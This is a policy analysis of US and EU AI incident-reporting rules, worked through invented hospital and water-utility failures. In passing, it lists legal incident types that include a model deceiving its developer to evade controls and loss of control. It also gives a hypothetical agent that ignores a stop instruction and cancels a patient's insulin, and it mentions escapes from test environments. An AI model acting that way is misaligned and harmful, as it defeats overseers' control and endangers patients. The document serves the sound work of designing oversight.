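Developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds. The table applies them to two invented cases. In one, a model is unavailable to 300 hospitals for three days. In the other, an update makes a model leave blood thinners out of discharge summaries. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's output.)

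| Critical safety incident | Three-day outage | Wrong clinical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury | Only if an intruder reached the weights | Only if an intruder reached the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | No, because the model did none of the three listed things | No, for the same reason |
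| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Probably not | Probably not |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | No | No |

If delays during the outage led to 60 deaths, the toll would exceed the law's threshold of 50, but a model that has stopped is not helping to build a weapon, committing a crime or evading anyone's control. The law does not define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that a developer that can't restart its model has lost control of it. But the phrase more naturally describes a model that acts against its developer's or user's commands.

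The clinical errors would take months to reach the threshold for harm. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, a fault spoiled 30 discharge summaries a day. If one faulty summary in 100 led to a serious injury, the total would pass 50 after about 170 days. Those injuries may or may not count as a single incident, but they wouldn't qualify either way, because leaving out a drug by mistake is not assault and a doctor signs each summary.

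A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person. For example, if an agent ignored an instruction to stop and injured a patient by cancelling their insulin, the developer would probably have to report it.

### Who receives the reports

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not require it to tell the hospital or utility in danger. If an AI agent were interfering with a water plant's pumps, the developer could comply by calling only the police, though it would surely call the plant too.

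The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which may depend on someone else telling the developer about it. SB 53 doesn't require vendors or operators to report incidents. A hospital may report a critical safety incident as a member of the public, but the office is only required to review reports from developers. The reporting form must ask for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to ask which products or services use the model, though the office could add that question.

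California's SB 53 also protects employees who disclose a serious danger to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who notices a fault while working on a hospital product may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

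| Information | Who receives it | Would a hospital or utility see it? |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Yes |
| A report on each new or substantially changed model | The public | Yes, but it need not include error rates |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Only if somebody passes on a warning |
| Large developers' summaries of risks from using models internally | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | No |
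| Protected reports from employees | The company, the Attorney General or a federal authority | No |
| Yearly summary of incidents | The Legislature and the Governor | Probably, without companies' names |

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The recipients could include the agency that licenses hospitals, but not a hospital or a city-owned water company. The Office of Emergency Services could still issue its own warning without sharing the report. It can already reach some utilities through the state's cybersecurity centre, which it houses and whose job includes sharing warnings with them.

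Some of this secrecy is justified, because a report might describe a weakness that attackers could exploit in another company's model. But a warning with the name of the affected model and the time of the fault would usually let a hospital check its own records, and would reveal much less.

Each public report on a new model must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions, and provide a way to contact the developer. A hospital could use the report to check whether a vendor is selling the model for a purpose its developer didn't intend. It would also learn of a new or "substantially modified" model, but probably not of a small update that made discharge summaries worse.

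### Penalties and the first year

A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, while the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would cost it $1.5 billion. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

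No count of the reports filed in 2026 seems to be public. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, outsiders can learn of a report, including any about the 2026 intrusions during tests, only if the developer or the state chooses to disclose it.

The first summary may also reveal little, because only a few companies train models this large and almost any detail could identify one of them. If the office received three reports, it might publish little more than that number. A fault reported soon after one summary might not be made public until the next, almost a year later, which is too long for a hospital still using the model.

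### For and against a narrow definition

The best argument for a narrow definition is that an emergency office can handle only so many reports. In the earlier example, 100 hospitals together filed one internal report a day about a faulty discharge tool. At that rate, California's roughly 400 hospitals would file nearly 1,500 a year about that one fault. If developers had to pass them all on to the state, the office's staff might miss a report about a stolen model.

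Sector regulators may also be better judges of ordinary failures. A health regulator can assess whether a missing blood thinner harmed a patient, but an emergency office would need outside help. Howell's *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) addresses which models should count as frontier, and warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively harmless ones.

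This division of labour works only if sector regulators collect the reports that the state does not, and in the US they mostly don't. The FDA does not review most note-writing tools, and CIRCIA, the planned federal rule on cyber incidents, would probably leave out failures not caused by an attacker. A bad update could therefore affect hundreds of hospitals without anyone being required to report it to any authority.

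SB 53's definition of an incident also fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI's risks so that lawmakers don't have to act blindly or wait for a disaster. But three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, so developers will mostly report failures after someone is hurt, and the law will produce little early evidence. The study calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

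*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

A separate category for service failures would address much of the criticism without overwhelming the office. Developers could report outages longer than four hours and updates they withdrew because of dangerous errors. If five developers each had one such event a month, the state would receive 60 reports a year. Developers would also need to send the reports to sector regulators and customers, and do so within hours, because a report that arrives after 15 days would not help during an outage.

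SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The review covers which models and developers fall under the law, but the department does not have to consider which incidents developers must report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that the state's original approach differed markedly from California's, but that an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two. Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's.

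| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Virtually the same | Virtually the same |
| Normal deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
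| Outside audit required | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Because the definitions are so similar, the outage and the wrong clinical advice would probably fall outside all three laws. The deadlines differ more, with California allowing five times as long as the other two states. That difference may soon matter little, because developers usually offer the same model nationwide and will have to prepare a report for New York within 72 hours anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary does not make clear whether Illinois's duty to report incidents begins in 2027 or 2028.

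New York's oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. If a reported incident threatened payments, the department could ask the banks it supervises whether they used the model. Illinois gives the work to its emergency management agency, which does not supervise hospitals.

The largest difference between the state laws is that Illinois will require an independent auditor to check every year whether developers follow their own safety plans. Neither California nor New York has a clear way to check this, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of results, so a hospital could read part of the evidence. But the plans concern catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass the audit even if its model regularly leaves out drug allergies.

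*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares the three laws and defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is persuasive for rules about how to build a model. It is weaker as a reason to leave outages out of reporting requirements, since a duty to report that a service has stopped would not become outdated when developers changed their methods.

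### Outside checks in California

In September 2026 California passed two laws about organisations that check AI, but neither requires developers to have their AI checked. SB 813 sets up certification for "independent verification organizations", which would review AI models and products for safety risks and recommend improvements. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the state must publish its criteria for these organisations by 1 May 2027. If a company chooses to be reviewed and is later sued over harm from its AI, the review is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability.

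This gives companies some reason to volunteer, but also a reason to choose a lenient reviewer. The quality of the scheme will therefore depend on whom the state certifies and whether it withdraws certificates from reviewers who miss obvious faults.

AB 1405 creates a register that all AI auditors must join and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Moses reports that the register starts in 2029. Developers can still decline to hire an auditor.

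SB 813 could help hospitals more directly than SB 53, because it covers finished products as well as the models inside them. A hospital could ask the vendor of a discharge tool for an independent review before signing a contract. The review would be of little use unless it tested the tool on realistic patient records, reported the number of serious omissions and named the version tested.

Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) directed agencies to speed up both laws. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including an emergency "kill switch" for AI models.

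On 18 November, the Governor of California then announced recommendations that would require companies to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards, expand incident reporting, and gain powers to order a shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. A shutdown could interrupt services that depend on the model.

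The wider reporting could matter most to hospitals and utilities, but the announcement does not specify which incidents it would add or who would receive the reports. If the wider reporting added only escapes from test environments, operators would learn nothing new about outages or wrong advice. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts on the recommendations, but none of the four is known mainly for running hospitals or utilities. Lawmakers should therefore ask operators what they need before writing the bill.

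Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in 2028. Lawmakers could speed this up with a two-thirds vote.

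### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen to rely on voluntary commitments from AI developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, committing to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

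Nothing in the Accord appears to be legally enforceable. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory framework. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and perhaps the President's displeasure, which could strongly deter a firm that wants government contracts.

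California's SB 53 could make some of the promises enforceable indirectly. It penalises large developers that break their own published safety plans or make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a developer wrote the promised audits into its plan and then cancelled them without changing the plan, the state could sue. The developer could avoid this by leaving the audits out of its plan.

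A hospital would benefit from the audits only if they covered its kind of use and it could see the results. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a safety team and a board committee, which would be useful to investors, but not test how often the developer's model recommends a dangerous dose. Large hospital groups could ask for the auditors' findings on updates and outages when negotiating contracts with developers. Small hospitals and water companies that buy through vendors would be much less likely to get those findings.

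### Federal proposals to override state law

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject (preemption). The Trump administration asked Congress for such a law on AI on 20 March 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a minor website. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that Congress had stalled on AI regulation while states passed more of their own. Congress does not appear to have passed an override by early December, so the three states' laws stand.

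Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is also targeting state AI laws, including California's. A presidential order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

Supporters of an override want one set of rules. Discussing a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it replaced a costly and confusing patchwork of state rules. The patchwork is less of a problem for frontier developers than in 2025, since the three laws now share most of their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a national standard in practice. The laws still differ on deadlines and audits, but a large developer can meet all three by following the strictest.

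California and Illinois have also prepared for a federal system. California can let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict, even if the state never receives the reports. Illinois has a similar rule, but the federal standard must include audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's.

The effect of a federal override on hospitals and utilities would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal law could require developers to warn affected operators through the information-sharing centres, which no state law does now. If nothing replaced the state laws, operators would lose the public reports on new models and Illinois's published audits, the main documents they can read under these laws. A broadly worded override might also cancel state rules on how hospitals use AI.

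## Two failures followed through the reporting systems

This section applies the reporting deadlines in force in December 2026 to two invented failures. In the first, a model update makes a drug-dosing assistant slightly less accurate at 40 hospitals. In the second, a different model later stops for 14 hours, so a water utility loses its operator assistant and six hospitals lose their record-keeping tools. After the dosing update, authorities would receive a few reports about injured patients and probably none about the rise in errors. After the outage, neither the utility nor the American hospitals would have to tell any authority.

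### A dosing assistant gets slightly worse

Twenty-five of the 40 hospitals are in the US and 15 in the EU. When a doctor orders a drug, the assistant reads the patient's weight and kidney function and suggests a dose, showing the guideline it used. It suggests a wrong dose in 2 of every 1,000 orders before the update and in 3 of every 1,000 after it. Doctors and pharmacists catch most of these. The new mistakes are the same kinds as the old ones, such as overlooking poor kidney function, so no one can tell from a single mistake that the update caused it.

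Day 0 is a Monday. The timeline assumes that the FDA treats the assistant as a medical device and that everyone takes the full time allowed.

| Time | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 2 a.m. | The developer updates the model without announcing it | The developer |
| Day 7 | The hospitals have placed 40,000 orders, with about 120 wrong suggestions instead of 80 | Nobody |
| Day 16 | A patient in Ohio bleeds badly after an overdose of a blood thinner | The hospital |
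| Day 21 | A patient in Belgium suffers kidney damage from too much of an antibiotic, and the hospital calls the vendor | The hospital and the vendor |
| Day 23 | The Ohio hospital finds that the assistant suggested the dose | The hospital's safety staff |
| Day 36 | The vendor reports the Belgian injury | Belgium's device authority |
| Day 37 | The Ohio hospital reports its patient's injury | The vendor |
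| Day 42 | The vendor asks the developer whether the model has changed, and describes the injuries | The developer |
| Day 57 | The developer reports the Belgian injury | The EU's AI Office |
| Day 67 | The vendor reports the Ohio injury | The FDA |

By day 67 the assistant has made about 380 more wrong suggestions than it would have made without the update.

| Who reports | To whom | By when | What the report contains | Who is not told |
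|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio hospital | The vendor, if the assistant is a device | 10 working days | The injury and the product | The other 39 hospitals |
| Vendor | The FDA, if the assistant is a device | 30 days | The injury and the vendor's analysis | Hospitals, unless they search the FDA's database |
| Vendor | Belgium's device authority | 15 days | The injury and the vendor's analysis | The FDA and the US hospitals |
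| Developer | The AI Office | 15 days after learning that its model was involved | The harm, the model and the root cause, if known | All 40 hospitals |
| Any US hospital | ECRI or a patient safety organization | Voluntary | Whatever staff noticed | Regulators, unless someone passes on a warning |

The two mandatory American reports may never be due. The assistant advises a doctor and shows its sources, so it probably falls outside the FDA's device rules. The Ohio injury might then stay in the hospital's own incident system, although some states require hospitals to report serious medication errors whatever the cause. The developer does not have to report to California, because a wrong dose is not a critical safety incident. The Belgian hospital could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report under NIS2, since the tool was running normally.

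EU device law comes closest to covering the real problem. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. But a manufacturer can count only the errors that hospitals report, and a hospital that sees three wrong suggestions in a week instead of two has no reason to report the increase.

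Reports about individual injuries are also weak evidence about the update, because two of every three wrong suggestions after day 0 would have happened without it. An investigator who studied the Ohio case in detail would probably be looking at an error the old version would also have made.

### What one hospital can see, and what 40 can

A hospital that places 1,000 orders a week expects two wrong suggestions before the update and three after it. Chance alone produces three or more in about a third of ordinary weeks, so a count of three means very little. (If errors occur independently and average λ a week, the chance of exactly *k* in a week is λ^*k* e^(−λ)/*k*!, which is the Poisson distribution.)

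An alarm is useful only if it rarely goes off by chance. Each alarm level in this table is high enough to limit false alarms to about one every four or five years.

| Who counts the errors | Average in a normal week | Average after the update | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm in one week after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3% |
| The 15 EU hospitals together | 30 | 45 | 46 | 46% |
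| The 25 US hospitals together | 50 | 75 | 70 | 73% |
| All 40 together | 80 | 120 | 105 | 92% |

One hospital would need about 40 weeks to place as many orders as all 40 hospitals place in one week. By then, the assistant would have made 1,600 extra wrong suggestions across the group.

If all 40 hospitals watched only their own counts, there would be a 74 percent chance that at least one of them reached seven errors in the first week. But one of the 40 also reaches seven by chance in about one ordinary week in six. Staff at that hospital would probably assume, usually correctly, that it was just a bad week.

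The pooled count depends on finding the errors and knowing how many orders the hospitals placed. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the chance of an alarm in the first week falls from 92 percent to about 62 percent. The number of orders matters because 120 wrong suggestions would have been normal if the hospitals had placed 60,000 orders that week. The vendor has the number of orders and the hospitals know about the errors, so neither can do the calculation alone. Tolerance-based monitoring would combine their data every week.

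### Fourteen hours without a model

The outage begins at 6 p.m. Eastern time on a Tuesday. A US water utility uses an assistant built on the model to sort alarms and look up procedures. Four US hospitals and two in Belgium use the same model through two other vendors to write notes and summarise records.

| Eastern time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | The model stops answering |
| 6:15 p.m. | The water operator goes back to the unsorted list of alarms |
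| 6:30 p.m. | Doctors at the US hospitals start typing their notes |
| 7 p.m. | The developer posts a notice on its public status page |
| 11:40 p.m. | The water operator overlooks a low-chlorine alarm among 90 others |
| Wednesday, 12:20 a.m. | A colleague spots the alarm, with chlorine at 0.3 milligrams per litre, and corrects the dose |
| 2 a.m. (8 a.m. in Belgium) | The Belgian hospitals notice the failure as clinics open, and go on to cancel 70 appointments |
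| 8 a.m. | The model returns |
| 6 p.m. | The developer's early warning is due in the EU, if it counts as a cloud company |
| Thursday, 2 a.m. | The Belgian hospitals' early warnings are due, if the disruption was severe |
| Saturday, 2 a.m. | The Belgian hospitals' fuller notifications are due, with final reports a month later |

The time difference makes the outage worse in Belgium. American hospitals lose their tools mostly overnight, while the Belgian ones lose a whole morning of appointments.

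| Who reports | To whom | By when | What the report contains | Who is not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian hospitals, if the disruption was severe | Belgium's cybersecurity authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Whether they suspect an attack, the effects, and later the likely cause | The water utility and US authorities |
| Developer, if it counts as a cloud company | The authority in the EU country where it is based | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | The length, effects and cause of the outage | US health and water regulators |
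| Water utility | Nobody, because chlorine stayed above 0.2 milligrams per litre | No deadline | No report | The state, the Environmental Protection Agency and CISA |
| US hospitals | Nobody | No deadline | No report | The FDA, the health department and CISA |

The Belgian hospitals have to decide whether 70 cancelled appointments count as a severe disruption, and two careful hospitals could decide differently. The developer would not have to report to the AI Office or California, because the disruption was reversible and the model had only stopped. An EU bank that had been unable to process payments for the same 14 hours, with customers affected in two countries, would have had to send its first report within a day.

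Everyone affected knows that something has failed, but nobody has a complete list of who was affected, because the developer knows only the three vendors and each vendor knows only its own operators. The public status page may be the only document that covers the whole outage, and it would list the hours but not the hospitals or utilities affected.

The missed chlorine alarm was the most dangerous event of the night, but it would appear only in the utility's own log. Other utilities that use the same assistant would therefore not learn that their night staff might struggle without it.

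### Four proposals

Reports that use the same fields are easier to combine. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a shared format for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a duty to report incidents to a national agency within 24 hours. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December, want to make critical services more resilient before they depend too heavily on AI.

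| Proposal | Would it catch the dosing update? | Would it catch the outage? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common format | Only if hospitals report small errors and someone counts them | Yes, if anyone files a report | Staff time for forms |
| National incident regime | Not as written | Not as written | Safety documents, investigators and staff on call day and night |
| Designation | No | No, but officials might know who was affected | Staff at the lead agency |
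| Resilience agenda | Only if it includes tests of each update | It would reduce the harm more than it would produce reports | Drills and spare systems |

### A common format for reports

Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible fields from four sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept those that appeared in at least three sources, added some that filled important gaps, and ended with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory.

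The definitions that go with the format suit both failures better than the EU AI Act's do. They cover a disruption of critical infrastructure without requiring it to be irreversible, so the outage could qualify. An incident can be a "series of events", which could describe a slow rise in dosing errors. Events that could plausibly lead to harm count as hazards, so the definitions would cover the missed chlorine alarm too.

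If each form took 15 minutes to fill in, reporting a week's 120 wrong suggestions would take 30 hours in total, or 45 minutes per hospital. Finding the errors would take much longer. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a format before they build their reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly and inefficient.

The main objection is that a format doesn't make anyone report. When the OECD published the format in March 2025, its AI Incidents Monitor drew on news stories, with plans to accept reports from the public. Reporters might cover the outage but would never hear of a third wrong dose in a week at one hospital.

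*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) provides a partial reply. It reviews reporting in nine US industries and finds that incomplete reports from different people can together give a good picture of incidents. For example, the FAA collects reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals through one main system and at least ten others. Researchers estimated that 91 percent of these collisions reached its database. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent that someone else had already filed.

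Combining reports this way would help with the dosing update, because the hospitals, the vendor and the developer each hold part of the evidence. But a slightly wrong dose may leave no trace, unlike a goose strike, which usually leaves some damage on the aircraft. The format would do little on its own and would be most useful if vendors were also required to count errors.

### A national incident regime

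Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

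Neither failure would qualify, because Ortega deliberately limits the regime to extreme threats. But the method would work well for ordinary failures if someone widened the regime to cover them. Suppose the dosing vendor had to claim in advance that its assistant would suggest a wrong dose in no more than 2 of every 1,000 orders. The pooled count would probably contradict that claim on day 7, and the report would be due on day 8 instead of day 67. If a developer promised to keep its model available 99.9 percent of the time, the model could be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, so the 14-hour outage would clearly be an incident.

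Nuclear power offers a precedent for reporting a failure that hurt nobody. In 2024 a US nuclear plant notified its regulator because a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, even though nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. A water utility that loses its alarm assistant for a night also loses a layer of protection, but it has nobody to notify.

Ortega does not estimate the cost. Staffing one telephone around the clock takes about five people, so desks at six developers and one agency would need about 35. Investigators would cost more because they must understand frontier models well enough to find out why one failed. Extending the regime to hospitals and utilities would add thousands of products and many more reports.

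Ortega acknowledges the strongest objection, that developers would make as few claims as possible so that they had less to report. Ortega proposes that the agency review each document before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would stop developers from avoiding reports by making fewer claims, but it would make reporting less predictable. Ortega criticises the OECD's definition of a serious hazard because staff may struggle to judge whether an event "could plausibly" lead to harm, but deciding whether an event weakens a claim about "unacceptable" risk takes much the same judgement. Numerical claims avoid this difficulty, but they are easier to write for a dosing assistant than for the risk of a biological weapon.

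Combining reports with enforcement also has a disadvantage. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, and they suggest a separate system for each.

### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

AI is not among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the US government recognises. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lead agency would coordinate protection of the AI industry, identify its most important companies and develop security standards. AI companies would also have to report under CIRCIA once its final rule takes effect.

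CIRCIA would probably miss both failures because neither involves an attacker. The proposal warns that many sectors could fail together because they rely on the same models, and that a decline in a model's performance is hard to identify from how it functions. That describes the dosing update well, but the proposal's recommendations concentrate on sabotage, theft and threats from foreign states.

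Designation might still help during an outage. If the lead agency had mapped which services relied on the model, officials could have called the water utility at 7 p.m. and advised it to put a second operator on the night shift. The agency would need the vendors' customer lists to make that map, which designation wouldn't automatically provide. Partnerships between the government and the existing sectors are voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*.

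The main requirement would be staff, which the most likely lead agency, CISA, lacks. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that the group wants CISA to lead. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 but planned to hire more than 300 people. The White House also left CISA off its new AI task force, Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Companies would also face more paperwork. The Government Accountability Office found that 80 of 117 federal cybersecurity reporting rules overlapped, according to CyberScoop's *CIRCIA* page.

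Opponents can point to the government's decision in 2024 not to designate space as a sector. Officials thought space systems were already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, while no authority manages AI's risks on the necessary scale, and that AI faces distinctive threats such as the theft of model weights. The point about regulators is persuasive, but the officials' reasoning also applies to AI, which is at least as widespread as satellites. A hospital's dosing assistant, for example, would still belong to health care. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told CyberScoop that AI's spread is a reason to choose a lead agency that can coordinate across all departments.

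That depends on how well the agency can coordinate. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a turf war over who would lead.

A more modest option is to add individual AI companies to existing sectors. Hayden said a new programme called ANCHOR-CI allows CISA's director to do this. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* describes CISA's recent shift from broad sectors towards the specific systems whose loss would do most harm, and adding individual companies would fit that shift. It would bring in the few developers whose outages matter most without a long argument over a seventeenth sector. Neither option would reveal the dosing update unless someone added a duty to report errors.

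### Building in resilience early

Pendleton and colleagues argue that critical services are repeating with AI what utilities did with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems in the 1990s, before dealing with the security risks, and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The Carnegie paper applies established methods for managing the risks of new technology to the problem and makes recommendations for federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations.

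Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* separately calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible, so that one failure does not spread. The water utility could run a simple stress test by switching its assistant off for a night, with a second operator in the room as backup. It might find that one operator can't keep up with 90 unsorted alarms. Four 12-hour drills a year, each with one extra person, would take 48 hours of extra staff time.

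The dosing update could be caught by testing the new version before patients depend on it. A drill would not reveal the problem, because the assistant never stops. The vendor could run 40,000 past orders through the new version and have pharmacists check every dose that changed. This would give about a 92 percent chance of noticing the problem, roughly the same as a week of use at all 40 hospitals, without putting patients at risk. The developer would have to announce the update before the test and keep the old version running during it.

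Pendleton and colleagues expect repairs to become much more expensive once services have built AI into their core work, and they think the current wave of investment can pay for precautions. But most of that money goes to AI companies and data centres, while hospitals and utilities would have to pay for their own drills. A small water company will receive little of it unless developers or governments share the cost.

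Drills are worth running now, even if AI is changing too quickly for anyone to know which precautions will suit it in five years. A night without the assistant tests the staff and the old procedures, so the result remains useful whichever model the utility buys next. The pace of change is, however, a good reason not to write detailed technical rules around today's models.
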